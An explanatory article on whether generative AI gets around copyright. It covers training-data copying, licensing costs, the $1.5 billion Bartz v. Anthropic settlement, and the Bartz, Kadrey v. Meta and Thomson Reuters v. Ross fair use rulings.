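# How generative AI avoids copyright and other obligations, and what that means for creators

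## What is the argument that generative AI gets around copyright?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video after its developer has trained it on many existing works, such as books, news articles, photographs and songs. Copyright law lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. Most of the training material is under copyright, and developers have mostly gathered it by scraping the web without asking the owners. Dozens of lawsuits over this were pending in the United States alone in May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's study of AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

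Most of those suits make the familiar accusation that a firm copied something it had no right to copy. Some critics accept that the firms may turn out to be largely within the law. They object instead that a firm can draw value from millions of works, sell a product that competes with the people who made them, and owe those people nothing, while every copyright stays formally intact.

### What copyright protects

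Section 102 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. §102) protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible form. It does not protect ideas, methods, concepts or discoveries. Facts are not protected either, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example. Copyright covers only expression, so a novelist may own every sentence of a book about a father and son crossing a ruined country, but others are free to use the idea of the journey and her style of short, bare sentences.

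A copyright owner has several exclusive rights, and the most important for AI is the reproduction right, the right to make copies. It covers copies of all or part of a work, including inexact copies if they have substantial similarity to the original, meaning that they are too close to its protected expression. Anyone else who wants to make copies needs a licence, which is the owner's permission, usually given for a fee. Copying without one is infringement unless a defence applies.

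The main American defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors, case by case, and the copier has to make the case:

1. The purpose of the use: a new purpose (a "transformative use") helps the copier, and a commercial one tends to hurt.
2. The nature of the work: copying a novel is harder to excuse than copying a factual record.
3. The amount: how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
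4. The market: what the use does to sales of the original or to its value.

The creator of a work is often not its rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright. A newspaper generally owns what its staff reporters write, and a songwriter may have signed her songs over to a publisher. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) restates the usual economic case for copyright, which is that no rational person would bear the uncertain cost of creating a work without getting exclusive rights to it. That case depends on money reaching creators, and owners do not always pass it on. Brookings' policy commentary *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) argues that the deeper conflict over generative AI is between the companies that own content and their own workers and suppliers.

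### How training makes copies

A generative model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model produces nonsense. To train it, the developer runs examples through it, measures how far each result is from the expected one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This requires copying the examples. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary of a federal court's account, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a working copy of each book it selected from its central library, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a "tokenized" copy in which number sequences stand for short runs of characters. It copied the tokenized version repeatedly during training. The court also assumed, for the purposes of its ruling, that the finished model retained a compressed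 copy.

Hardly anyone disputes that the copies made to prepare training data fall under the reproduction right. Whether a model's weights also contain copies is disputed. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out to the U.S. Copyright Office that the image generator Stable Diffusion was available as a 4-gigabyte file, although its training set held around 80,000 gigabytes of images. No compression could fit all those images into that file. Yet some models can return a near-identical training image when a user types the right name, and the Office reasoned that the image must then be in the weights in some form. In its view, copying the weights infringes only where the model has kept substantial protected expression.

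### The argument in steps

1. Developers copy very many works to train their models, and for most of them they pay nothing.
2. Not paying lowers the cost of building a model, and so the cost of what it produces.
3. The output usually copies no particular work closely enough to infringe.
4. It competes all the same with the works used in training, and with whatever their makers produce next.
5. Copyright therefore stays in force while creators lose income. The outcome is lawful but unprotected.
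6. Courts that apply the present law may leave things this way, because the law concerns copying and the loss comes from competition.

The argument assumes how much firms save and how much creators lose, and it has to prove both. The claim that output seldom infringes is better supported. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) print a passage by ChatGPT that any reader of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* would recognise as an imitation, though it does not appear in the novel. They expect most output to fall short of substantial similarity, except for passages a model has memorised. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the authors suing Anthropic did not allege that infringing text had reached users. Defenders of the firms rely on the same premise. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the more data a developer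 trains on, the less any single work matters to a given output.

The two sides can agree on much and still disagree about whether the law is at fault when creators suffer losses without infringement. Critics say that in many fields style is most of what a buyer pays for, so a law that protects expression but not style lets firms freely sell close substitutes. Defenders reply that the law is working as intended. They argue that a right over style would give individual creators control over broad areas of creative work, would be impossible to define clearly, and would harm later artists. EFF says copyright "punishes infringement, not competition", and on that ground rejects the theory of market dilution, under which large numbers of competing AI works would count against fair use.

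Historical precedent also partly supports EFF. John Philip Sousa predicted in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy composition, and Hollywood later compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, but both industries survived. The video recorder did not make films, though, so the camera, which did make portraits, is a better comparison with generative AI. EFF rightly observes that the camera led to photojournalism and a revival of portraiture, but that doesn't show what happened to the earnings of portrait painters, which is what worries the critics.

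Liang and Lu try to resolve the stand-off by testing whether an output depends on a work, rather than whether it resembles it. Under their criterion, an output infringes a work if the model could not have produced it after training on everything except that work. Their main theorem describes what happens as the training set grows. If extreme works are exponentially rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), the share of possible outputs that depend on no single work approaches one, because the model could produce the same outputs from the remaining works. If distinct works keep turning up (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some outputs may depend on particular works indefinitely.

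This result is about an abstract model of creation, and nobody knows which case describes novels or songs. Still, it shows a problem with trying to fix copyright by widening the test for infringement. AI output may depend heavily on a million romance novels together but hardly at all on any one of them, and copyright protects each work separately.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's "end-run"

The best-known early version of the argument is *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They were responding to a lawsuit the *New York Times* had just filed against OpenAI. The complaint contained many near-verbatim copies of *Times* articles that ChatGPT had produced, which copyright experts thought put the newspaper in a strong position. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disclaimed any legal expertise, thought the copies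 had almost nothing to do with the real harm.

They separated the copying that happens in training from the copying that sometimes appears in output. The complaint about output assumes that people use ChatGPT to read paywalled articles for free. They thought this highly implausible, since a user would often have to coax the text out paragraph by paragraph, and there are easier ways around a paywall. They thought the harm came from innocent questions. In their example, ChatGPT answered a query well because Kashmir Hill, a *Times* reporter, had published a groundbreaking investigation in 2020. The answer did not visibly copy her wording, and a typical user would not have known where it came from.

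They then proposed a test. If AI firms fixed their products so that no infringing output ever appeared, their business model "would be entirely unaffected". If the firms instead had to license everything they trained on, they would most likely go out of business at once. If that is right, a legal fight over output is about something the firms could give up without harming their business.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described three ways to stop infringing output. A developer can put instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that steers a chatbot), train the model further to refuse or paraphrase, or add a separate filter that checks text against a search index as the model writes it. They trusted the filter most. A critic whose work on image generators the essay had cited replied beneath it that a filter may recognise Mario and still miss a picture by a little-known wildlife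 photographer. If he was right, filtering would be least useful to the creators with the least money to sue.

The second half came without figures, but the industry itself told the U.S. Copyright Office much the same thing. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, doubted that generative AI would be possible without fair use. Both had an interest in sounding alarmed. They were arguing that training should stay free, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treated the point as a sign of how much the firms were taking. The test also concerns a duty to license *all* training data, so it leaves open whether firms could manage if they had to pay for some of it, or pay a modest fee for all of it.

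People have always summarised and imitated each other's work, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not think copyright should have stopped them. They thought the balance had shifted because machines now do it automatically, at vastly greater scale, for companies with far more market power than any artist or publisher. A magazine can legitimately summarise the week's news, but a summary button in every browser would probably put many publishers out of business, because readers would not need to open the articles.

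Narayanan and Kapoor feared that the *Times* suit would end in a pyrrhic victory. The newspaper would win on output but lose on training, and the firms would fix their output and go on scraping. Everyone except the *Times* would be worse off, and lawmakers would believe the matter settled. US courts have since ruled on training itself. Two federal judges found it fair use in 2025 in suits over books, as Cooper and colleagues recount. In September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, rejected the fair use defence for a legal search engine that generated no text of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the remedy to come from policymakers, through a change in copyright law or by other means. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, goes further, arguing that copyright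 might be the wrong tool altogether.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Lawyers and economists have a more exact term for an end-run around a rule, regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it does in substance what the rule covers while avoiding the burden the rule imposes. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract published on TaxProf Blog (2010), described it as exploiting the gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The examples in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) include tax shelters, shadow banking and companies that move across borders.

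Legal scholars were using the term "copyright arbitrage" before chatbots arrived, and the internet radio service Pandora is a clear example. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, charged ordinary radio stations and their online arms 1.7 percent of revenue, but charged internet-only services more. In 2015 Pandora bought KXMZ-FM, a small station in Rapid City, South Dakota, for $600,000. Nothing changed for Pandora's listeners. The company's lawyer wrote that it wanted the lower rate, and that at least 16 of its 20 biggest internet radio competitors already had it. The term applies whether one sees the purchase as a dodge at songwriters' expense or as a sensible response to a lopsided rule.

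The label fits generative AI less neatly. Pandora had no other use for the radio station it bought, whereas AI firms copy books because they need the text, and would do so whatever legal categories applied. The result is similar, though, because a firm gets the commercial benefit of a great many works, as a licensee would, without paying for licences. The label suits some AI practices better. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026), for instance, argues that the boundary between copyright and privacy law is blurring, and that AI companies exploit this to obtain data.

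### Three kinds of avoidance

Talk of "getting around" copyright covers three kinds of conduct that have little in common legally.

A firm can break a rule and pay afterwards. A judge ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its downloading of pirated books was unlawful. The case led to a $1.5 billion payment to copyright owners, the largest copyright recovery ever according to Cooper and colleagues. Whether Anthropic still benefited overall depends on what licences would have cost at the start and what it gained by not waiting for them.

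A firm can also use an exemption, such as fair use or the European Union's text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying for automated analysis. Rightsholders can opt out of the broader EU exception. EFF would object to calling this avoidance, since such limits are part of what copyright is for. The objection has force, because a firm that relies on an exemption is doing what lawmakers or judges have said it may do. The critics' best answer is that the older fair use rulings on mass copying dealt with tools for searching and indexing books, not tools that write new ones.

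Finally, a firm can act where no rule applies. Someone who sells a story in a living novelist's style but copies none of her sentences needs neither a licence nor a legal defence. The novelist then depends on the firm's goodwill for any protection. Brookings notes that OpenAI made its image generator refuse requests for the style of a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles", and users quickly produced many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

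A single developer might download a pirated novel, train a model on it under fair use, and sell stories that read like the novelist's own. Higher damages for piracy would deter the download, and a narrower fair use exemption would restrict the training. But a competitor who had paid for the book and licensed it for training could still sell such stories.

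## How much do AI firms save by not paying for training material?

A firm that trains a model on a novel could owe three payments: the shop price of a copy, a fee to the rightsholder for permission to train on the book (a training licence), and a royalty every time the finished model produces something. These payments differ greatly in size and in how they affect the price of what a model makes, though people who complain that AI firms "don't pay" tend not to distinguish between them. A firm buys a copy once, for a few dollars. A training licence costs more, but if the fee is flat, it stays the same however much the model is used, whereas a royalty grows with use.

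### Buying copies

Copies of books are cheap, even when a firm needs millions of them. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) estimates that Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, which works out at between $5 and $25 a book. After downloading pirated books, Anthropic bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them. The trial judge said this cost many millions of dollars. Carrier and Slater expect other developers to do the same if courts stop them from using pirate sites, and say that authors would earn little or nothing from it.

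AI firms would save very little by not paying for books if the purchase price were the only expense. A million books at an assumed $20 each would cost $20 million. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so buying the books would have added about a quarter of one percent to that spending.

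### Buying the right to train

Prices for training rights are harder to find, because the parties rarely publish them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that its owner, News Corp, had a deal with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. In July 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. The picture library Shutterstock earned about $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. The clearest price for books dates from November 2024, when HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year training deal at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author.

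Multiplying up these figures would not give a reliable estimate of the industry's saving. The news agreements also cover showing readers summaries and extracts, so a licence for training alone would cost less. The sellers have the best archives or the best lawyers, and a local paper or a hobbyist's website could not expect the same rate.

The three big record companies, Warner Music Group, Sony and Universal, sued Suno and Udio in 2024. Both start-ups make software that turns a typed description into a song. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), and with Suno later that month. eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno* reports that neither Warner nor Suno disclosed the financial terms of their settlement.

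Some terms of Suno's deal with Warner Music Group are public. Suno agreed to retire its existing models, build new ones on licensed music, stop free users from downloading songs, and cap downloads for paying users, who can buy more, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. The new models came out in September 2026. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno's product chief said that the company shares revenue with rightsholders but would not say how much. He also said that the new models drew on technical and preference lessons from the earlier ones, so Suno did not start entirely from scratch.

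Suno had more than two million paying subscribers, and as of February 2026 its annualised revenue was over $300 million, or about $150 per subscriber. Whatever Warner's share of that revenue, the amount it receives rises as Suno grows, unlike a flat fee. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026) reports that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, forecast to investors in August 2026 that AI licences would "contribute materially" to growth in subscription streaming revenue from the 2027 financial year. Warner's revenue in the previous quarter was $1.86 billion.

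The most publicised licence of 2025, between Disney and OpenAI, produced no price. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that users of Sora, its video generator, would be able to make clips with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters for three years. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy further shares. The announcement did not mention training. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said that it was ending Sora and that the two companies were winding down the partnership. The deal had been entirely in warrants, with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Insiders said that the companies never finalised it and that no funds changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

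### The *Bartz* settlement

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic agreed to the settlement two months after a June 2025 ruling that excused the training but not the piracy. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

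The settlement covers 482,460 works, a small part of the millions of files that Anthropic took. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. It also needed a registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, made within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Those conditions shut out many authors. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a novelist who complained that her publisher had failed to register three of her books and would still take half the money for the two it did register.

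The $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 for each of the 482,460 books. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded about $101.6 million. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books. Using the reduced fees and the number of claims, the novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $3,127 would be left for each claimed book, to be shared between author and publisher where both still hold rights. The court received 54 objections and comments. Several objectors called the sum too low, and the judge overruled them all.

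In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading and later copying of those books, including any training, up to 25 August 2025. They kept all claims about output and future conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it has stated that neither library was in the training material of any model it released commercially. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses how narrow this release is. The proposed Google Books settlement, which a court rejected in 2011, would also have released future claims, for at most a tenth as much per book.

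Three appeals followed in August 2026. Two came from law firms and concern only the attorney fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). A class member filed the third, which also concerns the unregistered books and the size of the payments. The administrator still scheduled a first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. That round pays about $2,203.56 a book, roughly 70 percent of each award. The last $450 million was originally due in September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 made it payable within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026).

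### Was it cheaper to pirate the books?

US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, which are set per infringed work and require no proof of loss. The ordinary minimum is $750 a work, and the maximum, for wilful infringement, is $150,000. An infringer who had no reason to know they were infringing can owe as little as $200 a work. The table applies several possible prices to the same 482,460 books.

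| Basis for the price | Per book | All 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| One lawful copy, assumed at $20 | $20 | $9.6 million |
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| *Bartz* settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins training offer, three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Statutory maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about 155 times the assumed price of lawful copies and about 2 percent of the maximum statutory damages. Authors who felt short-changed were comparing the payment with that maximum, which was never a likely result. The judge noted that courts have seen a due process problem in very large statutory awards to big classes, and she warned that a loss at trial would have left the authors with nothing.

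How much Anthropic should have paid depends on whether the law required a licence for training. Under the June 2025 ruling, it could have bought the books and trained on them without one, so piracy saved it perhaps $10 million but led to a $1.5 billion settlement. If it had needed training licences, the only public per-title price for books suggests that it paid less than a firm that asked permission first. That comparison is rough, because the HarperCollins price covered three years of future use of selected titles and the settlement covered no future use.

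The settlement also doesn't account for the value to Anthropic of having the books years before it paid for them. Even a few months' lead is worth a great deal in this market, but nobody has estimated what that early access was worth. When the last instalment fell due, the full $1.5 billion was less than 2 percent of the $81.3 billion the company had just raised from new shareholders. So the settlement gives firms a strong reason to buy their books but much less reason to license them.

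### Is AI output cheap because the training material was free?

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm with a billion users had to pay $5 billion a year for training licences. That would be $5 per user a year, or about 42 cents a month. If each user asked for a thousand outputs a year, it would be half a cent per output. Even that overstates the effect on price, because the fee stays the same however many outputs people ask for. A firm competing for customers has to cover the computing cost of each extra output, but it can spread a fixed fee however it likes.

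If the firm instead owes a royalty of one cent per output, the same users cost it $10 each, or $10 billion in all, and the bill rises with every request. Someone who generates 100,000 pictures to flood a stock-photo site adds $1,000 to what the firm owes, compared with nothing under the flat fee. Critics who worry about the volume of AI output should therefore care a good deal about which kind of payment a licence contains. Suno caps downloads and sells extra ones, which is closer to the royalty than to the flat fee. However, it is Suno's customers who pay by the song, and what the labels get for each one is not public.

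The $5 figure makes the bill look easier for firms to bear than it would be, because it divides the bill among all users, most of whom use chatbots for free. If 50 million subscribers had to cover the whole $5 billion, each would owe $100 a year, a steep addition to a $20 monthly subscription. A firm might well cut back its free service as a result, though the cost of producing each output would stay the same.

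If an illustrator charges $200 for a picture, an AI picture would still be far cheaper with a royalty of one cent or even one dollar, because the machine does not need an afternoon to draw it. Free training material is at most a small part of why AI output is cheap, and the critics' argument is weaker on this point than it often sounds.

Current spending supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was larger than its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By September 2026 it had committed to buy $518 billion of computing power, largely without the right to cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, based on figures that *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, treats as reported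 rather than filed. Close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. The hypothetical $5 billion licence would have added about 15 percent to OpenAI's costs that year, and would have exceeded Anthropic's revenue. By October 2026, however, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, enough to pay such a bill for 26 years.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), a position paper, estimates that the datasets behind large language models cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the datasets would cost $500 million to $50 billion. The paper also raises the question of whether AI firms could afford to pay fairly.

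However, the estimate is based on the labour cost of writing the text, and a licence would usually cost much less. A newspaper has already sold its articles to readers and advertisers, and it can license the same articles to more than one AI firm. The estimate still shows something that the half-cent calculation leaves out, which is that most of today's models would not exist in anything like their present form if the firms had been obliged to commission their material. Free material therefore has far more effect on whether a good model can exist than on the price of a paragraph it generates.

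### Could the firms pay, and would only the giants survive it?

Rightsholders argue that if a start-up can license music from all three of the biggest owners, a company with billions in the bank can hardly call licensing impossible. The law firm CMS, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Warner, Universal and Sony have all licensed their catalogues for training to a start-up called Klay Vision. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reports that Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff that licensing was the company's "most effective lever".

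Music is about the easiest case for licensing, however, because three companies own much of what a music generator needs. Those companies had sued Suno and Udio, which settled under the threat of statutory damages, so the price probably includes something for ending the lawsuits. Axios read the settlements as proof of the labels' leverage when they act together. Warner and Sony clearly don't think AI firms will license music without lawsuits yet, since they sued Anthropic in August 2026.

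Carrier and Slater argue that licensing everything would not work elsewhere. No register lists all copyrighted works and their owners. Copyright attaches automatically to every web page, and whoever writes a comment on Reddit or under a local news story owns the rights to it. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and old publishing contracts often don't settle whether the author or the publisher can license a book for training.

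The *Bartz* settlement tested how hard copyright owners are to find, and the results for books were encouraging. The administrator sent notices to potential owners of 99.5 percent of the listed works without having them returned as undeliverable, and owners claimed 91.3 percent of the works. The administrator estimated its costs at about $15 million, or some $31 a book. But these were registered books with ISBNs, which are among the best-documented works, and $31 is reasonable only because the payment is $3,000. Spending that much to pay for a blog post worth a fraction of a cent would be absurd. Carrier and Slater make a similar point about images. Stability AI was worth roughly $1 billion when its image generator became popular, and it had trained on more than two billion images. Giving the artists the entire company would have amounted to a single payment of about 50 cents an image.

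Carrier and Slater's larger worry is that licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Google and Meta can already train on what people post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, because their terms of service allow it. Google also has its 40 million scanned books. A newcomer would have to buy or scan everything it needs, and copyright owners might refuse to license their work for a product that threatened their own business. They quote the legal scholar Xiyin Tang, who expects a market with a few giant sellers and a few giant buyers.

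The arithmetic supports Carrier and Slater if the licence fee is flat. The $5 billion licence that cost a firm with a billion users $5 per user would cost a rival with ten million users $500 per user and put it out of business. If the fee is a share of revenue, a small firm owes less, which may be why this kind of licence suits a company of Suno's size. If a rule made firms pay, the damage to competition would therefore depend on how it set the price, and Carrier and Slater say little about that.

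Licences would change little at the top of the market, because a company that cannot commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power will not match Anthropic however cheap its books are. The most exposed firms are smaller developers that could afford to train a modest model but not to negotiate with thousands of owners first. University researchers are in the same position. If the licence fee were a share of revenue, researchers who sold nothing would pay next to nothing, but they would still have to find the owners and get them to agree.

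## Is it lawful in the United States to train on copyrighted work without permission?

AI firms owe training fees only if the law requires a licence, and as of early December 2026 it is uncertain whether it does. Congress has passed no rule on AI training, and the Supreme Court has not decided a case about it, so the answer depends on fair use, which judges apply case by case. Three rulings matter most so far.

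| Ruling | What the firm copied | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal trial court, California, June 2025 | Millions of books, some bought and some pirated | Claude, a family of language models | Training was fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, same court, another judge, June 2025 | Pirated books | Llama, a family of language models | Fair use, on the evidence in that case |
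| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, federal appeals court (Third Circuit), 29 September 2026 | 2,243 short summaries of points of law | A legal search engine | Not fair use |

The two California rulings do not bind other judges. The Third Circuit's ruling binds the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. No appeals court will review the *Bartz* ruling on training, because the authors and Anthropic settled.

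### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought print books, scanned them and threw the paper away. It put files from both sources into a central library that it meant to keep permanently, and chose training books from it.

Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training Claude, scanning the purchased books and keeping the pirated ones, rather than deciding whether building Claude as a whole was fair use.

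Judge Alsup found Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. People buy novels to read them, whereas Anthropic used them to train a model on patterns of language so that it could write something else. Alsup compared this to a person who reads widely to become a writer and doesn't owe a fee each time she draws on what she has read. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing text, and he said they would have had a different case if it had.

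Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy, which Anthropic then destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow.

Anthropic argued that the pirated downloads were excused as well, since their eventual purpose was training. Alsup disagreed because Anthropic had kept the books as a general library, including books it had decided not to train on. He doubted that any firm could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Buying a copy afterwards did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He sent the claims over the pirated library to trial, and Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement before the trial began.

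### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training Llama on their books. The company's staff had first discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers often did not hold the rights Meta wanted because authors had kept them. Meta then gave up on licensing and downloaded the books from pirate libraries.

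Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he gave most weight to market harm. Users might get the books from Llama for free, but tests designed to make it repeat the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words of any of them. The authors might lose licence fees, but he held, as Alsup had, that the law does not count that loss. AI-written books might also compete with the authors' books and reduce their sales, a harm called market dilution. He thought that argument could have won the case, but the authors had barely raised it and had no real evidence for it.

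Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments" and that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling affected only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action. He expected that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances and that firms would generally have to pay. He did not need those views to decide the case, so they are commentary (lawyers call it dicta), and other judges may give them whatever weight they like.

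The authors' claim that Meta distributed their books has yet to be tried. Meta downloaded many of the files through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer downloading a file normally also sends pieces of it to other users. The June 2025 ruling did not decide whether Meta had distributed the books this way. Even if training is fair use, sending copies to other users would need a separate legal justification.

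### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, is a database of court opinions used for legal research. Anyone is free to use the opinions, but not the headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Westlaw's editors try to keep each headnote to 800 characters.

A three-judge panel, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. Ross built a search engine that took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court opinions. To train it, Ross hired LegalEase, whose writers produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and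 the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Ross argued that its use was transformative because its users never saw a headnote. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court accepted that training "arguably" made a slight difference. But it found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross used the headnotes to build a tool that helped researchers find the law, which was also Westlaw's purpose in using them.

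Ross also relied on older cases in which software firms had copied a rival's code to make programs work together. Courts excused that copying because it was the only way to reach the unprotected, functional parts of the program. The court rejected this comparison, writing, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because they were quicker.

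The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped Ross a little. The court gave Ross no credit for copying only about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross needed none of them. The facts on market harm were very bad for Ross. It had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and hoped to replace it, and some law firms had switched. Ross closed its service in 2021, well before the ruling, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

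The court noted that Ross's AI was not generative and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright lawyers still expect the parties in other AI suits to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in a rightsholder group's commentary, argues that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad fair use, faults the court's treatment of both merger and fair use. The merger doctrine denies protection to a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea, and there are not many ways to state a point of law accurately.

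### Does a licensing market rule out fair use?

Some press coverage made *Ross* sound far broader than it is. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that under the ruling, AI training is not fair use when a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. Such a rule would decide most of the pending cases against the AI companies, because firms now sell training licences for books, news, pictures and music.

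The court did not state such a rule in its holding. Montgomery-Reeves rejects fair use because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and because it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Brinsa likewise writes that the market-harm analysis depended on Ross's attempt to build a substitute in Westlaw's market.

The claim probably comes from the trial ruling that the Third Circuit was reviewing. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Judge Stephanos Bibas held in February 2025 that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", a line that the law professor Sag (2025) quotes and criticises. It was one of several reasons for the ruling. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas, who had earlier left fair use to a jury, changed his mind because Ross had not produced enough evidence that its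 product was no substitute for Westlaw, or that there was no potential market for training data. The copier has to prove fair use, so these gaps counted against Ross. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters made the lost-licence argument again on appeal and said that it had refused Ross a licence before LegalEase supplied the material. The appeals court could rule for Thomson Reuters without turning the lost-licence argument into a general rule.

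Judges are wary of the lost-licence argument because it can be circular. Almost any copying deprives the owner of a fee she might have charged. If losing that fee always counted as harm, the market factor would go against almost every copier and little would be left of fair use. Chhabria rejected the argument in *Kadrey* for this reason.

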